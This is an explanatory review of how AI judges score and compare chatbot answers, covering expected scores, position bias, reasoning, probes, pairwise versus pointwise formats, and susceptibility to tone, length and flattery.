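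The mode is also more sensitive than the expected score to how the scale is divided into steps. Suppose a judge gives a 40% probability to 90 and 10% to each score from 61 to 66. The mode is 90. If the scale instead had one step for everything in the 60s and another for everything in the 90s, the lower step would hold 60% of the probability and become the mode. The expected score would be in the mid-70s either way, provided each step counts as roughly the middle of its range. Wang and colleagues found that moving from a 9-point to a 99-point scale reversed or changed more verdicts under the mode than under the expected score.

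### Penalising uncertain scores

Two answers can have the same expected score but very different spreads. Suppose a judge assigns one answer a 100% chance of a 7, and another a 50% chance of a 5 and a 50% chance of a 9. Both average 7. A risk-averse method ranks the first higher, because a substantial chance of a low score may mean the answer has a flaw.

In one version, Wang and colleagues subtract a penalty based only on the scores below the average. The second answer has a 50% chance of falling 2 points short, so the penalty is the square root of 0.5 × 2², or 1.4, and its score drops to 5.6. The first answer keeps its 7. In the nine-point test without explanations, the penalty raised RewardBench accuracy from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o gained 0.2 points and Llama lost 0.1. These differences are too small to matter much in choosing a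 method.

A cruder version uses the 1st percentile, so an answer gets a low score if the judge gives that score even a 1% chance. It beat the mode in most tests, including by 7 points for Llama on MT-Bench, but was generally less accurate than the expected score.

### Combining the two presentation orders

To reduce position bias, developers commonly run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. They usually take a verdict from each run and call a tie if the two disagree. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, and 40% when B comes first. The verdicts are A and B, so the result is a tie. Averaging the probabilities instead gives A 65%, so A wins, because the judge leans towards whichever answer comes first but leans further when that answer is A.

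Wang and colleagues tested this with judges that could choose A, B or a tie. When Llama wrote an explanation, averaging the two runs before choosing the most likely verdict raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench. Averaging first can only matter when the two runs disagree. GPT-4o contradicted itself less than Llama, and its gain on RewardBench was only 0.3 points.

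This also affects how to interpret the 92 wins. In the main pairwise ranking test, the judge had two options, and the researchers averaged the two orders before computing the expected score but not before taking the mode. With two options, the expected score and the mode give the same winner if both are computed after averaging. The gain in that format therefore came from averaging the orders first.

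### Which format worked best for which judge?

The best format depended on the judge. The table shows each judge's accuracy on RewardBench with the expected score, using whichever prompt worked better, with or without an explanation.

| Judge | Pointwise scoring | Pairwise scoring | Pairwise ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 76.8% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1% | 71.0% | 63.9% |
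| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2% | 70.8% | 69.7% |

GPT-4o did best when it chose between two answers, and the small judges did best when they scored one answer at a time. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge has to be fairly capable to make use of a second answer. The pattern is less clear on MT-Bench, where Mistral reached 80.4% with pairwise scoring and 74.0% with pointwise scoring. Four judges are also too few to show how capable a judge must be before comparison helps.

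The researchers tested listwise ranking only with GPT-4o, on lists of six or seven answers. To get the probability that answer A beats answer B, they compared the judge's probability of putting A at each place in the ranking with its probability of putting B there. The expected score had no real advantage in accuracy. When GPT-4o wrote the list directly, for example, the mode was 86.8% accurate on MT-Bench and the expected score 85.9%. But the expected score had a lower squared error in every test, so the probabilities still showed which verdicts were doubtful.

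### Should the judge explain itself first?

Wang and colleagues found that judges were often less accurate when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a rating, although this method, known as chain-of-thought prompting, often helps with mathematics. With the expected score, judges did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. Llama's pointwise accuracy on RewardBench was 72.7% with written reasoning and 79.3% without it.

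They attribute this to a narrower distribution. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise scores on RewardBench averaged 0.10 without an explanation and 0.04 with one. Suppose a judge notices a mistake in 60% of its explanations and then gives a 3, and otherwise gives an 8. Its average score over many attempts is 5. But in any one attempt, it has already written whether there is a mistake by the time it gives a score, so it puts nearly all the probability on one score. Those probabilities no longer include its doubt about what the explanation would say.

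Explanations did less harm when the developer read only the judge's text, as we would expect if that account is right. Across the four judges, dropping the explanation raised pointwise accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 points with the expected score but 1.4 points with the mode. GPT-4o's mode was slightly more accurate with an explanation. Small judges also needed explanations for pairwise ranking. Without one, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench.

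These were short explanations from models without special training in reasoning. Newer models learn to write long reasoning before they answer, and several studies have tested them as judges. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared three small Qwen 3 models with their "thinking" mode on and off. On RewardBench, thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times the computation. Its accuracy rose from 77% to 96% on the reasoning questions and from 60% to 79% on difficult chat. On safety, however, the same model scored 88% with thinking, lower than the 95% it scored without thinking when the prompt included a detailed rubric.

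The two studies mostly tested different things, so this result may not contradict the earlier one. Jayarao and colleagues had small judges choose between two answers and read the verdict from the text. Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning helps in that situation. In pairwise ranking with the mode, an explanation raised Llama's accuracy from 58.9% to 68.9%. The Qwen study did not measure expected scores, so it doesn't show whether long reasoning would beat a pointwise score taken from the probabilities.

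The benefit of reasoning seems to depend on the task. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on three collections of answer pairs. Reasoning helped most with mathematics and coding, where the judge has to check steps. It helped little with safety and factual knowledge and sometimes made judgments worse, in some cases because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

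The judge's ability matters too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the explanation made most judges less consistent, though a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly on difficult comparisons. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 judge designs with models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and found that the amount of reasoning affected neither accuracy nor leniency. The judges were already 96.5% accurate on average, which left little room for improvement. The study also compared only less and more reasoning, so it doesn't show that judges can do without it.

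Written reasoning is usually worth including when a small judge compares two answers, or when any judge has to check a calculation. For pointwise scores on open-ended answers, the evidence better supports leaving out the reasoning and using the expected score.

### Ratings from inside the model

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) looked for signals of quality other than the printed score. They first showed how poor that score can be. They had 12 judges rate answers to 5,000 prompts ten times each, at temperature 0.7. Even the most consistent judges gave their own most common score only 70–80% of the time, and some did so only 40–50% of the time. Ties were also common. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50% of pairs and at least as high in 93%, so about 43% of pairs tied. A ten-point scale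 reduced ties to 27%.

They then compared three alternatives. The first is the expected score. The second is the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the answer is good. The third is the output of a probe, a small classifier trained to predict quality from the model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text). A probe needs training examples, such as pairs of better and worse answers. All three give the same rating every time for the same input.

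The table shows average accuracy on ten collections of answer pairs. For the printed score, the researchers broke ties at random.

| Judge | Printed score, 1–10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
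| Prometheus-v2 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

The expected score was best or joint best for the first three judges but failed for the other two. Prometheus didn't follow the instruction to give only a score, so its probabilities at the position where the score was expected were useless, and Qwen3's probabilities were misleading. A developer should check a new judge's expected scores against known verdicts before relying on them. The probes worked for every judge the researchers tried them on, which suggests the activations can contain useful information even when the score probabilities don't.

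The advantage was in telling answers apart. Girrbach and colleagues also measured correlation with ratings from people or GPT-4, and there the expected score and the printed ten-point score were nearly equal, at 0.60 and 0.61 for Llama. The probability of "yes" did worse, at 0.53, because it is usually close to 0 or 1 and barely reflects degrees of quality. Rescaling these signals can spread out crowded scores. Girrbach and colleagues say it solves the calibration problem, but finding the scale that matches human ratings still requires some human ratings.

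In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested how well probes find wrong answers to mathematics problems when a person can review only 5% of the answers. They ranked answers by the judge's probability of "yes" and by a probe trained on activations from the same prompt. Across three open models and two sets of problems, reviewing the top 5% from the probe's ranking caught between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than using the judge's probability, with a median of 7.4. But the probes did worse on a set of problems they hadn't trained on. That test also changed the models' numerical precision and the allowed length of their answers, so the new problems may not be the only cause. A probe also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial judges.

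### When the interface hides the probabilities

Some interfaces show probabilities for only the most likely tokens. The OpenAI interface that Wang and colleagues used gave the top 20, enough for a nine-point scale. On the 99-point scale without explanations, however, the visible scores held only about 88–90% of the probability. The weighted sum of the visible scores must then be divided by that total, or an answer whose visible scores average 80 would get about 71. This correction still assumes that the hidden scores have the same average as the visible ones. Some models also write two-digit scores such as 73 as two tokens, 7 and 3, so the probabilities for the first token give only the tens digit.

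Other interfaces don't show probabilities. The usual substitute is to run the judge many times and average the scores. *G-Eval* took 20 samples at temperature 1 when GPT-4 didn't provide probabilities, and *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) did the same. A temperature below 1 makes likely scores appear more often than their probabilities imply, and at 0 the samples will normally all be the same.

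The number of samples a developer needs depends on how close the answers are. In the Moon example, the expected scores were 7.3 and 6.8. With 20 samples of each answer, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.2. Answer A would then have the higher average about 99% of the time, compared with scoring higher 52% of the time with one sample of each. A gap of 0.1 would need about 25 times as many samples for the same confidence.

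If a judge reasons before scoring, each sample should include new reasoning, so that the samples capture how much the explanations differ. Sampling only the final score repeats whatever the first explanation concluded. The gain from combining several runs may be small if each run returns only a choice between two answers. When Jayarao and colleagues combined several verdicts from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with thinking turned off, its average accuracy rose by less than one point, for three times the computation.

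## Do comparisons match human preferences better than separate scores?

A judge that scores two answers separately has to apply the same standard twice. If it happens to be stricter with the better answer, the worse one may get the higher score. Comparing the answers directly makes the judge's general strictness irrelevant, and the judge may also notice differences too small to change a score. *From Weights to Words* (2026), which describes a system that uses an AI judge to rate options on several qualities, reserves separate 0-to-5 scores for quick tests during development, because changes in the judge's strictness affect these scores more than they affect comparisons.

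Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, add that AI judges and people may disagree about what deserves each score. To test whether the only problem was that a judge overused certain scores, they adjusted its scores to match how often people gave each one. The average error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 points on a set of stories, but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on the SummEval news summaries. Because large errors remained, they concluded that the judge's standards differed from people's, and argued that this difference matters less when a judge compares texts.

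A comparison can produce a winner when there is no real difference between the answers. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini's separate scores for two answers differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of ten, yet the same judge picked winners when it compared them. A winner in a close comparison may reflect a small real difference or just noise, and researchers have to check the verdicts against human preferences to find out which.

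### The early experiments

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had six models answer 80 two-part questions and compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Counting ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time when it compared answers and 60% when it scored them separately. Two people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time in both formats. The advantage of comparing therefore came mainly from fewer ties. The researchers chose separate scores for the benchmark itself because they take less work when there are many models to test.

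Smaller judges seemed to gain much more from comparisons. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) tested open models on SummEval, which has 16 summaries of each of 100 articles. The table gives the Spearman correlation with human ratings, averaged over coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

| Judge | Printed score | Expected score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-3B | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
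| FlanT5-11B | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Comparing the printed scores with the pairwise results is not a fair test of the two formats. The judge generated each printed score at temperature 1, which adds noise. For the comparisons, the researchers read the judge's probabilities and used every pair in both orders, which gave 240 judgments per article instead of 16. Using expected scores and a more detailed prompt removed nearly all of the gap for the two Llama judges but not for the FlanT5 judges.

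Liu and colleagues used far fewer comparisons. Their method, PairS, sorts answers by merging small sorted lists into larger ones. It can also keep several possible orders when the judge is unsure about a pair. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, PairS reached a correlation of 0.53 with human ratings of coherence on SummEval, compared with 0.44 for printed scores and 0.45 for expected scores.

PairS did worse when most summaries had the same human rating. People gave 86.7% of the SummEval summaries the top rating for consistency, which measures whether a summary agrees with its article. For consistency, GPT-3.5's correlation with human ratings was 0.45 using PairS and 0.49 using printed scores. Liu and colleagues attribute such exceptions to the lack of variety in the ratings, since a sorting method has to put equally good summaries in some order.

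### Choosing the best answer to one prompt

Developers can improve a model's output with best-of-N selection, which means generating several answers to each prompt and keeping the one the judge rates highest. This depends on how well the judge ranks answers to the same prompt, which a correlation over a whole dataset can hide.

Suppose people score two answers to an easy question 9 and 8, and two answers to a hard question 3 and 2. A judge scores the same answers 8 and 9, and 2 and 3. Across all four answers, the judge's scores have a 0.95 correlation with people's because both are higher for the easy question, but for each question the judge favors the answer people rated lower.

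*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this problem on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from large Llama models, and GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg treated the dataset's existing reference score for each answer as correct, but acknowledged that it is only a proxy for true quality.

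The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 overall. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, it fell to 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, but they don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

Landesberg's main measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

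recovery = (quality of judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of best choices − quality of random choices)

GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the difference in quality between a random choice and the best choice. For example, if four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice averages 0.74 and the best choice gives 0.90, so a judge whose choices average 0.78 recovers a quarter of the difference. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice. One reason for these low results was that it used only about 20 of its 101 possible scores, so 67% of pairs tied.

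Landesberg then had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers in both formats. In the comparisons, it could choose either answer or call a tie.

| Format | Ties | Accuracy when neither judge nor reference tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

Comparing answers directly nearly tripled recovery, mostly by breaking ties. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied but the reference scores differed. When GPT-5 compared the answers in these pairs, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy. The judge could therefore detect many differences that its printed scores did not show. Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer that was easy to reject.

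The advantage of comparisons did not hold in a stricter test with four answers. Landesberg had the judge compare all six possible pairs for each prompt. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with separate scores. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is far above the 21.0% from the main experiment, so neither result is a good estimate of the typical difference.

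### Ratings and comparisons from the same source

If the two formats measured the same preferences, the answer with the higher rating would usually win the comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. For 42,000 pairs of answers, GPT-3.5 rated each answer from 1 to 7 and separately compared the two. People did the same for 500 pairs.

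| Result for a pair | GPT-3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same verdict | 42% | 41% |
| One gave a tie and the other a winner | 49% | 45% |
| They gave opposite winners | 9% | 14% |

The formats disagreed on nearly 60% of pairs, usually because one gave a tie and the other a winner. Even when both gave a winner, the winner was the same only 62% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 66% for people, compared with 50% by chance. The table implies a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.06 for GPT-3.5 and 0.11 for people.

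Disagreement is probably lower than these figures suggest when the answers are more varied. All the answers here came from one model, and about 80% received a rating above 4, so many pairs were close. People also disagree within a single format. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others and found only 62.7% agreement, even with half credit when just one side called a tie.

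The format people use to judge answers can also change which reward model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then chose the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each new prompt, and people judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers, the comparison-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people rated answers separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, which put the ratings-trained model slightly ahead.

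How well a judge matches human preferences depends partly on how researchers collected those preferences. Zheng and colleagues asked people to compare answers, which may favour a judge that also compares. But the human ratings in SummEval are separate scores, and comparisons often did better there too, so the collection method can't explain the whole advantage of comparisons.

### Making scores agree with comparisons

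In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) call this kind of disagreement score-comparison inconsistency. They count a pair as a conflict if the answer with the higher score fails to win the comparison, or if the scores are equal but the comparison has a winner. They tested 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. With a five-point scale, the share of conflicts ranged from 23.3% for Llama-3.1-70B to 36.7% for Llama-3.2-3B, and was 28.0% for GPT-4o.

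They argue that a five-point scale discards information. They have the judge score on a 100-point scale, then calculate the expected score from its probabilities and convert it to the original range. This reduced conflicts to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and 22.6% for GPT-4o. Most of the improvement came from using the probabilities, since an ordinary probability-weighted score already lowered the rates to 15.8% and 23.2%.

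Wang and colleagues' method made separate scores and comparisons more consistent, but it did not clearly make the scores more accurate. Its decimal scores rarely tie, so they avoid conflicts in which two responses get equal scores but a comparison picks a clear winner. Measured against human-verified reference scores on the five-point scale, the method came closer than the ordinary five-point score in 51.8% of cases for Llama-3.1-70B and 45.4% for Llama-3.2-3B.

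### Comparisons against expected scores

Many of the experiments that favour comparisons tested them against printed scores. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) also tested expected scores in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*. They used three collections of American political texts, in which people had compared pairs of texts for fear of immigration, negativity in campaign adverts, or grandstanding in congressional hearings. A Bradley-Terry model turned the human comparisons into reference scores.

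Five judges either compared texts or scored them one at a time from 1 to 9. Comparisons did better than printed scores, which bunched around a few numbers; Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most adverts a 1 or an 8. But expected scores did at least as well as comparisons. The table shows Spearman correlations with the reference scores when the prompt included five examples, with the comparison first and the expected score second.

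| Judge | Fear of immigration | Negative adverts | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.40 / 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.59 / 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.54 / 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.56 / 0.66 |

The expected score equalled or beat the comparison in 14 of 15 cases, even though the reference scores came from human comparisons. This suggests that much of the observed benefit of comparisons comes from avoiding the coarse printed score. But the texts were political and the judges measured a single trait, so the result may not hold for the overall quality of chatbot answers.

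Comparisons did better on a different measure, typical error, which was smaller for their scores than for the expected scores in 12 of the 15 cases. This measure matters to researchers who need the distances between texts and not just their order. It may favour comparisons, because a Bradley-Terry model produced both their scores and the reference scores, which could give the two sets similar spacing.

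Licht and colleagues also trained small models on the human comparisons, the way developers train reward models. After training on 2,000 pairs, DeBERTa-v3-large reached correlations of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.73 on the three collections, compared with 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66 for the best prompted judge. Training directly on scores needed more data. Someone who already has a few thousand human comparisons can therefore train a model on them and still score each text with a single call.

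### What comparisons cost

Scoring n answers takes n calls to the judge. Comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, and twice as many if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Sorting the answers by comparing pairs takes roughly n × log₂ n calls.

| Answers | Separate scores | Every pair once | Every pair in both orders | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 | about 64 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 9,900 | about 660 |
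| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 | 999,000 | about 10,000 |

Each comparison also uses more tokens than a separate score, because the judge has to read two answers. In Landesberg's test with four answers per prompt, six comparisons used more than twice as many tokens as four separate scores. With two answers, one comparison can replace two scores, and comparing them in both orders takes two calls, the same as scoring them separately.

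Developers can also compare only a sample of the pairs. *From Weights to Words* uses about 30 comparisons per item, so the total number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of items. For a large set of stories, Liu and colleagues first ranked 100 of them, then found each remaining story's place in that ranking. Comparing a new story with the middle one rules out half the ranking, and repeating this on the half that remains places the story in about seven comparisons.

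These shortcuts rely on the judge's preferences being transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Wang and colleagues looked for contradictions in groups of four answers, including cases where A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C don't tie. GPT-4o's contradiction rate was 11.7%, which fell to 2.8% when they added its probabilities from both orders of each pair before choosing a verdict. A developer who sorts answers can therefore get a more trustworthy ranking by judging each pair twice, once in each order.

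### When a task needs a grade

A comparison can't show whether both answers are bad. A teacher marking an exam has to decide how many points each student earned, not just which student did better. A developer who blocks every answer below a safety threshold also needs a score for each answer, even when only one is available.

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges could mark real exam answers. They collected 224 high-school students' solutions to 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry and derivatives. Four judges received each problem, the student's solution, and a reference solution with points for each step. The judges had to write out their reasoning before giving a score.

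| Judge | Same score as the expert | Wrong by two points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% |

A second person marked 50 of the solutions, and their scores matched the originals 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more, so the rubric was clear enough for people to apply consistently. The judges did better on 224 solutions that language models had written to the same problems; Gemini 3 Pro, for example, matched the expert on 67.6% of them. A developer who tests a judge only on machine-written answers could overestimate how well it would mark students' work.

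Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student solutions that Gemini 3 Pro misgraded by at least two points. In 26, the disagreement was about how serious an error was, often because the judge gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, the judge was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation.

These results show that a judge can be bad at giving separate scores even when the task requires them. The experiment didn't include comparisons, so it doesn't show whether they would produce more accurate marks. The two formats could be combined by having the judge compare each new solution with several that a teacher has already marked. The new solution's place among them would suggest a grade, if the marked solutions cover the full range of quality and the judge compares them accurately.

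### Choosing by task and judge

Small judges gained most from comparing in Liusie and colleagues' experiment but did best with separate scores in Wang, Zhang and Choi's. The two experiments had different baselines, which may be why their results seem to conflict. Liusie and colleagues' largest gains were over printed scores, while Wang, Zhang and Choi used expected scores. A developer with a small judge should therefore try expected scores before paying for comparisons.

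A stronger judge can also make separate scores good enough. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), separate five-point scores identified the answer that people preferred with an average accuracy of 67.8% for 11 open models and 80.0% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Giving the judges a reference answer raised these figures to 73.6% and 81.7%, and helped the weaker judges most. Like the second answer in a comparison, a reference answer gives the judge something to measure against, but scoring still requires only one call per answer.

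Landesberg had five judges score answers to the same 500 prompts and found a similarly large effect of judge strength. Recovery ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2. Some developers may therefore gain as much from changing the judge as from changing the format.

Comparison by a capable judge has the best support for choosing between two similar answers, especially if the alternative is a printed score that often ties. With four or more answers, a developer should test how often each format finds the best one, using prompts like those the system will receive. For ranking a large collection, expected scores need much less computation and may be just as accurate if the judge's probabilities are available and reliable. Exams, safety thresholds and other tasks with a pass mark need separate scores, and someone has to check those scores against human grades.

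## Which format is more easily swayed by tone, length and flattery?

A judge that compares two answers can detect differences too small to change a score, but some of those differences have nothing to do with quality. If two explanations of the Moon's phases are equally correct but one is worded more confidently, a judge that has to pick one may choose the more confident explanation for its tone.

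Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, call this distracted evaluation. A developer asks the judge to assess one quality, such as how well an answer follows instructions. A distractor is a feature that leaves this quality unchanged. The judge is distracted if adding the feature changes its verdict:

R(y_f | x, p) ≠ R(y | x, p), although p(y_f) = p(y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, y_f is the same answer with the feature added, and p is the quality the judge should assess. R is the judge's verdict, and p(y) is how good the answer really is on that quality.

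The researchers tested assertiveness (a confident, authoritative tone), wordiness (longer and more complicated language) and flattery (an overly polite, agreeable tone). Their judges were two small open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, and two large ones, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Each judge compared pairs of answers in both orders, with ties allowed, and scored each answer on its own from 1 to 7, using expected scores.

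### Equal answers and rewritten answers

The first test used answers whose quality a program can check. Each of its 400 prompts contained a question and three formatting rules. For example, one prompt was a question about how to pay taxes, and its rules required exactly three paragraphs, three given keywords, and bullet points in one paragraph. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all the rules, then rewrote them to include a distractor. The judges were told to consider only the formatting and to ignore length. Since both versions followed every rule, the correct verdict was always a tie.

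The second test used MT-Bench. The researchers recorded which answer in each pair a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to include a distractor, without changing its facts or correcting its mistakes. They counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

| Judge | Ties on equal answers: separate scores | Ties on equal answers: comparison | Flips on MT-Bench: separate scores | Flips on MT-Bench: comparison |
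|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.6% | 2.4% | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.5% | 6.5% | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.0% | 7.3% | 8.9% | 32.3% |

On average, the distractors flipped about 35% of comparisons and 9% of verdicts from separate scores. The three distractors were almost equally effective on MT-Bench, and large judges were no more resistant than small ones. On the equal answers, large judges were swayed most by confidence, while small ones often favoured wordiness.

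The 35% probably overstates the bias somewhat. MT-Bench has no formatting rules for checking that the two versions are equally good, and some readers would reasonably prefer a politer or more expert-sounding answer. Some close verdicts might also flip after any rewording. Testing a neutral paraphrase would show how many, but Tripathi and colleagues report results only for the three distractors.

They also tested whether tone could change a ranking of six chatbots. They made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive and recalculated all six Elo ratings, which estimate strength from wins much as the Bradley-Terry model does. When Llama 3.3 70B compared answers, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B all rose sharply. The ranking based on separate scores changed less, but it was probably less accurate to begin with, since it had placed GPT-4 in the bottom three, below Alpaca-13B,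 a far weaker model.

### Robust or merely insensitive?

A low flip rate alone doesn't show that separate scores are better, because a judge that gives every answer a 5 never flips. The high tie rate raises the same doubt. Expected scores rarely tie, so the researchers presumably rounded them before counting ties, which can hide bias. Suppose a judge's expected scores for two answers are 5.3 and 5.1, and a confident tone adds 0.3. Rewriting the second answer in that tone raises its score to 5.4, enough to win a comparison. Both answers still round to 5, so the separate scores don't show the bias, even though it is equally large in both formats.

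Tripathi and colleagues' best evidence against this explanation is a test with answers of unequal quality. They wrote worse answers that broke one, two or all three formatting rules, and made some of them more assertive. The two large judges had to rank the answer that followed all the rules above the worse one. When the worse answer wasn't made more assertive, the judges usually got this right in both formats, especially when it broke more rules. The assertive tone made comparisons much less accurate, particularly when the worse answer broke only one or two rules, but hardly changed the accuracy of separate scores. A judge that was merely insensitive would have given both answers the same score and failed the test.

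This shows that judges scoring each answer separately can detect a broken formatting rule and ignore a confident tone. But the prompt told the judges to check the rules one by one, which makes a violation easy to find. The test included no weak arguments or subtle factual errors, which are harder to spot, and it covered only one distractor. All four judges date from 2024, and none wrote out its reasoning. Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models because those models had a strong position bias and did not give access to the probabilities the study needed.

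*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of AI judges for recorded speech, shows that separate scores can hide a judge's preference. Every judge that compared clips preferred the louder one after a 6-decibel increase, but separate scores often didn't show this. One judge, UniSRM, gave almost the same scores to clips with and without added silence, yet strongly preferred the clips without it when it compared them. The judge could detect the silence, but its scores were too coarse to show it. Coarse scores are unaffected by biases this small, but they would also miss real differences of the same size.

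Chen and colleagues had seven judges give graded scores for whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They then converted the scores into verdicts, using a cut-off strict enough to keep the verdict the same after at least 90% of harmless edits. On average, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits, but it changed after only 31.9% of the edits that human annotators confirmed had made a claim go too far. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56% of those edits.

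The judges were worst at noticing unjustified confidence. They caught 21% of edits that removed a hedge, such as "may", and 23.5% of those that added an intensifier, such as "substantially". The confident tone was an error they should have caught, whereas in Tripathi and colleagues' formatting test judges were right to ignore it. Separate scores may therefore be resistant to assertiveness partly because judges don't notice it. All seven judges gave graded scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether judges would have caught more of these edits in comparisons.

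Pairwise scoring, in which the judge reads both answers and grades each, falls between the two formats. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like answers sound in 47 languages, judges identified the preferred answer up to 18 percentage points more often with this format than when they graded each answer alone. The judge may give both answers the same grade, so it doesn't have to pick a winner when they are equally good. Tripathi and colleagues didn't test this format, so its resistance to distractors is unknown.

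### Why did a larger study find almost no length bias?

In June 2026, a much larger study of comparisons seemed to show that judges no longer favour long answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. To measure length bias, they had the judges compare 2,391 pairs of MT-Bench answers and correlated the difference in length with the verdict. The highest correlation was 0.010. They conclude that length bias has become a much smaller practical concern since 2023, but warn that they used only one comparison prompt.

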